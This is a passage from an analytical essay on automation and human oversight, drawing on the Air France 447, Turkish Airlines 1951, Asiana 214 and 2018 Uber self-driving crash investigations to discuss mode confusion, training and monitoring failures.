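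Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and this time continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled the nose up. The airframe began to shake. As he kept pulling, the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 degrees, where it stayed for the rest of the flight. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three speed displays correctly showed 185 knots. The original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was now stalling. It reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

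At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking control. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately without a word. The captain entered the cockpit five seconds later, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was far into a stall. At such a steep angle, the probes could not measure the airflow properly, and the speed readings fell very low. When all three were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switched the warning off. Designers had chosen this rule to prevent false alarms when the airflow is too weak for the sensors.

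At about 02:12:17 the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning sounded again. Lowering the nose must have seemed to cause the problem to a pilot who did not know that the warning stopped when the speed readings were invalid. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA matched two of those restarts with a nose-up input. The angle of attack never fell below 35 degrees while the sensors could measure it. The recording ended at 02:14:28, with the nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

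### Why the crew never recognised the stall

The BEA concluded that the crew had not connected the loss of speed readings with the right procedure and had never diagnosed the stall. It found reasons in the aircraft's design, the pilots' training, the crew's teamwork and the surprise itself.

The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the message screen listed the many resulting system failures without clearly identifying the cause. The speed scale normally shows a marker for the stall warning speed, but the marker disappears when the flight control computers reject the speed readings. The pilots therefore heard a stall warning with nothing on their displays to confirm it. The warning had also begun with two brief bursts, which are easy to dismiss as false. The BEA cited research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm, especially one that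 conflicts with what they see.

The flight director may have misled them too. Its two crossbars on the main display show a pilot how to move the stick to follow a computed path. The bars vanished and returned several times as the speed readings came and went. When they returned at 02:10:26, their guidance was for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and during most of the long stall warning it was for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The procedure for unreliable speeds requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but neither pilot did. The recorders show where the bars were but not whether the pilot flying was following them.

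The pilots may also have wrongly thought that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learn that excessive speed is a grave danger and that it can cause shaking, as a stall can. Modern airliners are much more tolerant of high speed than pilot training suggested. The BEA calculated that an arrow predicting the aircraft's speed probably indicated acceleration around the time the long stall warning began, because a recovering sensor had produced a sudden jump in its reading. By 02:12:02 the thrust levers were at idle, which would make sense to someone worried about going too fast. The crew of a Birgenair Boeing 757 that crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996 had faced a similar contradiction. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, attributes that aircraft's false speed readings to a possibly blocked probe and notes that the pilots received an overspeed warning and then a stall warning.

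Air France had trained all three pilots for unreliable speed readings within the previous fifteen months, and the pilot flying only four months before the accident. But the exercise was set just after take-off, which the airline considered the most critical time because the ground is near, with the normal control law working and no alarms. Pilots had to set the pitch and thrust for a climb, whereas the drill at 35,000 feet is to set a pitch of 5 degrees. The co-pilots' recorded stall exercises dated from their initial courses on a smaller Airbus, in 1998 and 2004. Neither had trained to fly an A330 by hand at cruising height in alternate law, where the controls respond differently in roll.

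The captain had made the co-pilots' cooperation harder before he left. He did not name his deputy in front of them both, only implying that it was the pilot flying, who had much less experience than his colleague. He also gave no instructions for crossing the storms ahead, although the pilot flying had repeatedly raised the subject. Once the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced man took the lead informally. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and said so, but his requests did not settle who was in charge or what path they were trying to fly. The pilot flying never stated his intentions. The side-sticks on an Airbus also move independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

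Surprise explains the first few seconds better than what followed. The BEA found the initial pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, given the shock, a false drop of about 300 feet in the displayed altitude, and the unfamiliar controls. It found it much harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling. Investigators ruled out a badly adjusted seat and were left with several possibilities. He may have been absorbed by the roll or the messages. He may also have started, more or less consciously, the climb above the clouds that he had wanted for the previous half hour. A startled reflex does not last for minutes, so by the time the long warning sounded, the problem was that the pilots misunderstood or did not know what the aircraft was doing. They had most of the numbers but could not make sense of them, which in Endsley and Kiris's terms is a loss of the second level of situation awareness,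 understanding.

### Crews who survived the same fault

The BEA examined thirteen other cases of unreliable speed readings in cruise on A330s and closely related A340s from five airlines. In every case the autopilot disconnected by itself, and in twelve the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of a speed reading lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, compared with 29 seconds on flight 447's left-hand display. All thirteen aircraft stayed within the flight envelope.

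In these successful cases, the pilots flying concentrated on the aircraft's path and either held the usual cruising pitch or descended. Height varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet that followed stall warnings. The recorded data and the pilots' accounts showed no crew carrying out the procedure's memorised steps, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable speed.

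A stall warning sounded on nine of the thirteen flights, mostly because turbulence briefly raised the angle of attack. In a wider set of seventeen statements from crews who had landed safely, the BEA found that pilots had noticed the warning but many thought it inconsistent with the situation.

The closest comparison is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, which the BEA kept separate from the thirteen because it had no crew report. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled their sticks back, one of them as far as it would go, and the pitch rose by 8 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. People on board were briefly weightless, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

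So the pilot of flight 447 was not alone in pulling back at first, or in not using the procedure. The flight differed from the others because its crew kept climbing and responded to a sustained stall warning with nose-up inputs. This difference counts against the idea that any crew would have crashed. The comparison also counts against treating the procedure as a working safeguard, since none of the crews had used it. It cannot give a failure rate, because the board chose only cases with enough data, and the duration of the fault and the roughness of the air varied between them.

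Air France pilots reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning. Two captains wrote that the failure could be destabilising because a crew had to interpret so much at once. After the accident, the airline searched its flight data and found six more incidents. It had been pressing Airbus for a solution since autumn 2008. Airbus replied that ice crystals were the probable cause and that no available probe could eliminate the risk. Air France had given its pilots some information about the incidents, but the BEA judged that it was not enough to make them see blocked probes as a danger during cruise.

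These earlier incidents became central to a criminal case. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that verdict and convicted both companies, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. It fined each the maximum of €225,000. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

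The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The BEA, which does not assign blame, had included the pilots' inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall in the sequence of events that led to the crash. The two positions are compatible if the court meant legal responsibility, because a company can be legally responsible for leaving pilots unprepared even if the pilots' actions were also a physical cause.

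### Had the pilots lost their flying skills?

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, including none. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. Many people took flight 447 as proof that automation had made pilots forget these skills, as Bainbridge's argument about unused skills would predict. The pilots in the study had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

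A larger study raises more concern about pilots' manual flying skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach manually, without the flight director, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite this result alongside a 2010 simulator study with a similar finding.

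The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured precision, and a pilot's flying can become less precise and still be good enough. They also compared existing groups of pilots, who may have differed in ways other than practice.

The pilot flying on flight 447 fits the long-haul pattern. In the thirty days before the accident he had flown 61 hours but made only one landing and two take-offs. His first movements of the stick were abrupt and much too large for that height. But "decay" is a doubtful description, because he had never been taught to handle an A330 manually at 35,000 feet in alternate law. He brought the roll under control within about 45 seconds, but he and his colleagues did not recognise what the instruments and the stall warning meant. That failure is much closer to the weakness that Casner and colleagues found, although the pilots they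 studied were not facing a stall, so the study supports this reading only indirectly.

Experiments on surprise come closer to the situation in the cockpit. Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) had eighteen Boeing 747 pilots deal with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when these events were presented as they were in training, but their responses were slower and varied much more from one pilot to another when the events were unexpected. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots recover from expected and unexpected stalls in a moving simulator. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

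This suggests that a pilot can pass a stall exercise and still mishandle a stall, because the exercise partly tests whether the pilot can carry out a known response to an expected problem. It doesn't show that surprise alone could produce four minutes of confusion. Volunteers in a simulator also know that some emergency is likely and that nobody will die, so the experiments probably understate the effect of surprise.

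### Practice since the accident

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, in training and on ordinary flights. The FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce flying skills. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. The FAA replaced the alert with a new one in 2017 and issued broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path in 2022. All of this was advice, which airlines could follow as far as their schedules and policies allowed.

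There is little evidence that the FAA's first alert, which asked for more practice in manual flight, changed how much pilots practised. Three years later, in 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who train to use and monitor automation also stay proficient in manual flight. As Gan and Gan report, the Inspector General also found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots fly manually.

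The mandatory recent-experience rule is a weak substitute. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. The pilot flying on flight 447 had made eight take-offs and seven landings in three months on his long-haul aircraft, so such a minimum would hardly have singled him out. Nuclear regulation is stricter. Gan and Gan note that a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter to stay active, and must practise specified abnormal events every year.

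More hand-flying on ordinary flights would have only partly prepared pilots for this kind of handover. Pilots can fly a departure or an approach manually, but at cruising height aircraft pass within 1,000 feet of each other vertically, and the rules there depend on automatic height control. Pilots therefore have to practise the handover in a simulator, and the simulators of 2009 reproduced a full stall poorly. Even for its investigation, the BEA could simulate the aircraft's behaviour only until 02:10:54, because after that the flight was outside the range that test flights had covered.

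Upset recovery training addresses the problem more directly. It teaches pilots to prevent, recognise and recover from upsets, which are unintended departures from the attitudes and speeds of normal flight. A 2013 US rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, upset recovery and manual flight without reliable airspeed, using simulators that could represent a stall properly. Indonesia AirAsia 8501 crashed in a stall similar to Air France 447's in December 2014, before that deadline.

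How airlines run the exercises may matter as much as whether they hold them. Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a later surprise than those who had practised the same skills in a predictable order. The experiment tested only twenty pilots, soon after the training, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond on a night flight months later.

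## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214, whose crews misunderstood what was controlling speed

When flight 447's autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded and both pilots knew they had to fly by hand. Two other crews let their aircraft become dangerously slow while coming in to land because they thought the automation was still holding the speed. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, stalled and hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

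Both aircraft had an autothrottle, a system that controls engine power by moving the thrust levers. It was on during both approaches, and a word on the pilots' displays correctly showed what it was doing, but neither crew realised that it had stopped controlling the speed.

### Thrust, pitch and modes

A pilot can control an aircraft's speed with thrust or pitch. More thrust makes it faster, and raising the nose makes it slower. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch. Which one holds the speed depends on each system's mode, meaning the task it is performing. In cruise and on approach, the autothrottle normally varies the thrust to hold a speed the crew selected. In some climbs and descents, it sets a fixed thrust instead, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose.

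Pilots select some modes with buttons. The computers enter others automatically when certain conditions are met or when a pilot overrides the automation. Abbreviations along the top of each pilot's main display show the current modes. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which function the automation is performing, and it happens easily when a mode changes without anyone requesting it.

The autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines 737 was in "retard flare" mode, which normally idles the engines just before touchdown and appears on the display as RETARD. On the Asiana 777 it was in HOLD, which leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot has put them.

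### Amsterdam: engines idling at 2,000 feet

Flight 1951 was a training flight with passengers aboard. The first officer was flying, the captain was instructing him, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter began giving false readings shortly after take-off, for reasons the board never found. During the approach it showed a height of minus 8 feet.

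The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one registered a failure. It had registered none, so the autothrottle used the false height, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot had used a false position. Flight 1951's autopilot was using the right altimeter, which gave the correct height.

The crew had some warning. A horn that normally means the landing gear is not down sounded several times during the descent, while the captain's display showed minus 8 feet. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter, and the safety pilot later said it had failed. But nothing in their manuals or training explained that the autothrottle depended on this altimeter.

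Retard flare starts only if the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are well extended, the autothrottle is holding a selected speed and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude. Controllers had lined the aircraft up so close to the runway that, at 2,000 feet, it was above the glide path, the slope to the runway marked by a radio beam. The crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute to get down to it. The aircraft was then no longer holding a selected altitude, so all four conditions were met. RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays and the thrust levers moved to idle.

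The pilots expected idle thrust at that point because they needed to descend and slow down. Idle thrust became a problem when the aircraft reached the glide path and needed power to stay on it at a steady speed. The autopilot kept to the glide path by raising the nose, and the speed fell.

| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | Aircraft lines up with the runway |
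| about 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | RETARD appears and the engines go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed falls below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | Stall warning starts |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | stalled | A pilot moves the levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | ground level | | Recording ends |

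For 24 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft flew slower than the speed the crew had selected. The displays showed the speed falling and the nose rising, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and flashed. The captain was reading out the landing checklist, and the safety pilot was handling messages to and from the cabin. Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon an approach in such poor visibility if they had not finished these preparations by 1,000 feet. The captain called out 1,000 feet and later 500, and the crew continued the approach.

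When the stall warning began, the pilots could still have recovered the aircraft by immediately applying full power and lowering the nose. The first officer pushed the thrust levers a little more than halfway forward, but then the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted him. In retard flare mode, the autothrottle pulls the levers back as soon as a pilot stops pushing them, and it now pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off three seconds after the warning began. Another six seconds passed before anyone pushed the levers fully forward, and by then the aircraft was too low to recover.

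### San Francisco: an idle setting that nobody was correcting

The trainee captain flying Asiana 214 had 9,684 flying hours but only 33.5 on airline flights in a 777. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that marks the glide path was out of service, so the pilot had to judge the descent by eye, with the help of lights beside the runway that show more white when an aircraft is too high and more red when it is too low. He was "stressed" about the approach, according to the NTSB slide presentation *Operational Factors*.

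Five nautical miles from the runway, Asiana 214 was about 400 feet too high, according to the NTSB timeline reproduced in Albright's *Case Study*. Boeing's test pilots later tried to continue the approach from roughly this point in a simulator. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), citing the accident report, says they could not stabilize the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed.

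At 11:26:26 the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. He expected a faster descent, but the crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,500, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose began to rise. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Because he had overridden the levers by hand, the autothrottle changed to HOLD.

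HOLD makes sense in an ordinary flight level change descent, where the engines idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Here the autopilot was off and the pilot was using the nose to aim for the runway, so neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle was controlling speed. The pilot believed that the autothrottle was "always working". None of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing the display change.

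Asiana's pilots had an unrelated, informal habit that nearly corrected the mistake. On a visual approach, they would switch off both pilots' flight directors and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. When the autopilot is off, switching off both flight directors returns a 777's autothrottle to its speed-holding mode. This crew switched off the left one while the right one stayed on. Had both been off for a moment, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. According to the NTSB, the 777's manuals did not mention this feature.

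| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 ft | 165 knots | HOLD has been on the displays for five seconds |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 ft | 151 knots | Aircraft is about 240 ft too high |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed correct, height almost correct |
| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Runway lights all red |
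| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | An alert chimes |
| 11:27:43 | about 90 ft | 110 knots | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:46 | 39 ft | 103 knots | Stall warning starts |

At 500 feet, where Asiana's pilots had to decide whether an approach was stable, the speed was exactly right and the height was nearly right. But the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, so it would soon be too slow and too low. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to industry figures cited in the accident report.

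As the lights turned red, the pilot raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. He recalled thinking that four red lights would mean failing the flight. At about 200 feet the instructor noticed the speed was around 120 knots and wondered whether the autothrottle was working. He said "it's low", which the other pilot apparently took to mean the height. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about ten seconds later, below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. *'The human must be the boss'*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, reports that NTSB investigators said acting nine seconds sooner could have been enough. That would have been at roughly 200 feet.

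### What the two boards blamed

Both boards found that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed and should have abandoned the approach earlier, but they differed in how much weight they gave to other factors.

The Dutch board first cited the faulty altimeter, which had led the autothrottle to cut the power too soon, and then the crew's failure to notice the falling speed and to carry out the stall recovery correctly. It described the accident as a convergence of circumstances and criticised air traffic control for lining the aircraft up in a way that hid the fault. It also noted that the captain might have gone years without practising recovery from an approaching stall, because European rules required the exercise only when a pilot qualified on a new type of aircraft.

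In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the NTSB included only the crew's actions and omissions in the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and delayed the go-around. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which the board said Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were poor communication, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

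The probable cause statement looks harsher on the Asiana crew than the investigation was. An investigator named Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that the statement listed four failures of human performance in chronological order, and that the team had then asked why they happened. The accidents also differed in that a component had failed on the Turkish Airlines aircraft at Amsterdam, whereas Asiana's 777 had worked as its designers intended.

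Boeing had known about the hazard behind the Amsterdam accident since at least 2004. That year it added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure not to use the associated autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. Its safety review board also considered two incidents in which retard flare had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in.

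After the accident, the Dutch Safety Board asked whether the same restriction should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing objected that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. It also said that the fault was too complex for one checklist, and that switching systems off in flight would needlessly remove functions that still had a backup. The board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place to address the problem, but thought Boeing should have told pilots about it in 2004, and Boeing could not explain why it hadn't.

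The objection about identifying the failure is reasonable, but it undermines Boeing's earlier conclusion. If a fault is too obscure for a checklist, pilots have to catch its effects by watching the speed, and Boeing was relying on them to do so without telling them why they might need to. Boeing also had incomplete information, because crews seldom reported the fault. Pilots did not report two similar incidents shortly before the accident, since the fault did not recur on the ground or on the way home.

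Some critics think the board was still too lenient on Boeing. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that experts had blamed "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" at Boeing in unpublished studies. The published report did criticise Boeing's decisions in 2004, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis.

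Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but said the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. The airline argued that Boeing should have designed the system to do so even after it entered HOLD. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED. When the NTSB published its conclusions, Asiana issued a statement welcoming the attention to the autothrottle's complexity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014).

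Robert Sumwalt, a board member who had flown for an airline for 24 years, came close to Asiana's view. He told the public meeting that he did not think the crew was incompetent. He said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do", and that his training might have misled him. He also said a pilot could work out the aircraft's behaviour by piecing the documents together, but that the documents did not present it clearly. AOPA reported that the board members did not seem to agree fully on how far to go to prevent a repeat.

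Airline policy is the hardest of these factors to assess. Asiana told its pilots to make full use of automation, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That is plausible for a pilot who was struggling to fly by hand. Lack of manual practice explains less about the Amsterdam crash, where the autopilot was flying until after the stall warning and the pilots' failure was in monitoring.

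### "The human must be the boss"

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the Asiana crew had relied too heavily on systems they did not fully understand. Automation had made aviation safer, he said, but "even in highly automated aircraft, the human must be the boss."

Neither crew had to understand the autothrottle to see that the aircraft was too slow, because the speed was on the display in front of them. In each case, more than 20 seconds passed between the aircraft falling below its target speed and the stall warning. A pilot who treats speed as a personal responsibility will check it whatever the automation is supposed to be doing.

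But both crews did try to take charge, and it went badly. When the Asiana aircraft began an unwanted climb, the pilot overrode the automation and, in doing so, switched off the speed control he was counting on. The first officer at Amsterdam pushed the thrust levers forward at the right moment, but the autothrottle pulled them back. A pilot can have full authority over a system and still lose control of the aircraft if overriding the system has effects the pilot doesn't expect.

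A mistaken belief about the system also affects where a pilot looks. FlightGlobal reported that the Asiana pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed has a reason to direct limited attention to the runway, the lights and the checklist. The finding that the crew misunderstood the system therefore helps explain why they did not monitor the speed, and telling pilots to be the boss doesn't correct that misunderstanding.

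Hart also said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types", according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014). In an NTSB press release that A Life Aloft (2014) reposted on a pilots' forum, he said that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties". This makes the designer partly responsible for whether a pilot can be in charge.

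That October, Hart emphasized the pilots' role more. Marsh reports in *Acting NTSB chief says automation affects professionalism* that Hart, in a speech, was amazed that a 10,000-hour pilot had been nervous about landing by hand on a clear day. Hart said a pilot who had spent 9,000 of those hours on autopilot was no expert. He also claimed that the pilots of Air France 447 had never seen a loss of airspeed readings, even in training. All three had practised one, though not at cruising altitude. More practice might have made the Asiana pilot calmer and quicker to notice the speed, but it would not by itself have taught him what HOLD did.

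### What changed

A week after the Amsterdam accident, Boeing sent the known facts to every airline flying the 737. In 2010 the Dutch board asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and asked US and European regulators to ensure that the autothrottle's response to false heights was corrected. It also asked for pilots to have regular practice in recovering from stalls on approach. The 2013 US rule required American airlines to provide a more demanding form of this training.

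The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the San Francisco accident. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve training on the 777's autothrottle modes and automatic activation, and it called for a review of how regulators had certified the system. Asiana had already announced more simulator practice in landing without automated guidance.

Both boards also wanted an earlier warning of low speed. The Dutch board asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible warning and to make it mandatory if it proved effective. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruise, and on Asiana 214 it came at 124 feet, too late to help. The NTSB asked for an alert suited to landing that accounted for the aircraft's height and the time its engines need to build up power. Such an alert would help even a crew that had completely misunderstood the modes, because the pilots would only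 have to respond to the low speed.

Training in modes has a less encouraging history. ICAO's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* draws on 50 cases studied by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US government and industry experts. In every case the pilots failed to return the aircraft to the intended path promptly. The team blamed inadequate training and knowledge of the system, and automation that was unexpectedly incompatible with the pilots' actions. In one example, which closely resembles Asiana 214, a pilot made a manual input that would have been right with the autopilot off, but the automatic thrust was in a mode that did not support it.

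The team did this work in 2008, before either accident, so its cases cannot show the effect of the later changes, but they do show that the industry already knew about the problem. In 2016 ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, was still asking for better guidance on mode awareness, because the modes were complex and airlines' instructions to crews varied widely. The ICAO working group on automation dependency has since found that weak mode awareness remains common. Training has clearly not eliminated such errors, but nobody can say whether it has made them rarer without a count of how often crews misread a mode and recover.

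## The Uber test car in 2018 and its paid safety operator

In 2018, Uber was paying people in Arizona to sit at the wheel of cars that drove themselves. Their main job was to watch, whereas the crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco were landing aircraft as well as monitoring automation. On the evening of 18 March, one of the Uber cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

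The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. On routes Uber had mapped in advance, the system did all the driving, including turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. When the collision happened, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision from the system's data and from cameras that filmed the road and the operator.

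### What the system made of Herzberg

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predicted where it would go. It based this prediction on the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

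Two design choices made these predictions fail. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The goals it could assign to pedestrians also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

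| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
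| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing from left to right. A short series of her positions would have shown this, but the system kept discarding them. When it kept a classification long enough to use her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible.

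### One second without braking

The system now registered an emergency, but its design blocked braking for the next second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

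After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its own limits. Its maximum braking was 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The later it recognised a hazard, the less likely it was to brake hard. In this crash the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

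The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the collision with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber solved the engineering problem of running the two systems together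 by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

These decisions made the operator the only fallback. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The one-second pause made sense only if someone was already watching the road, since the system gave no warning. Uber had not programmed the car to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although its operator training included them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests.

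### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

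The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used to record events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time, and the streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. Video from the car shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the recording. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet away, as Herzberg entered the left lane. The estimate looks cautious, because a car travelling at 44 mph needs only about 70 feet to stop at 0.92 g.

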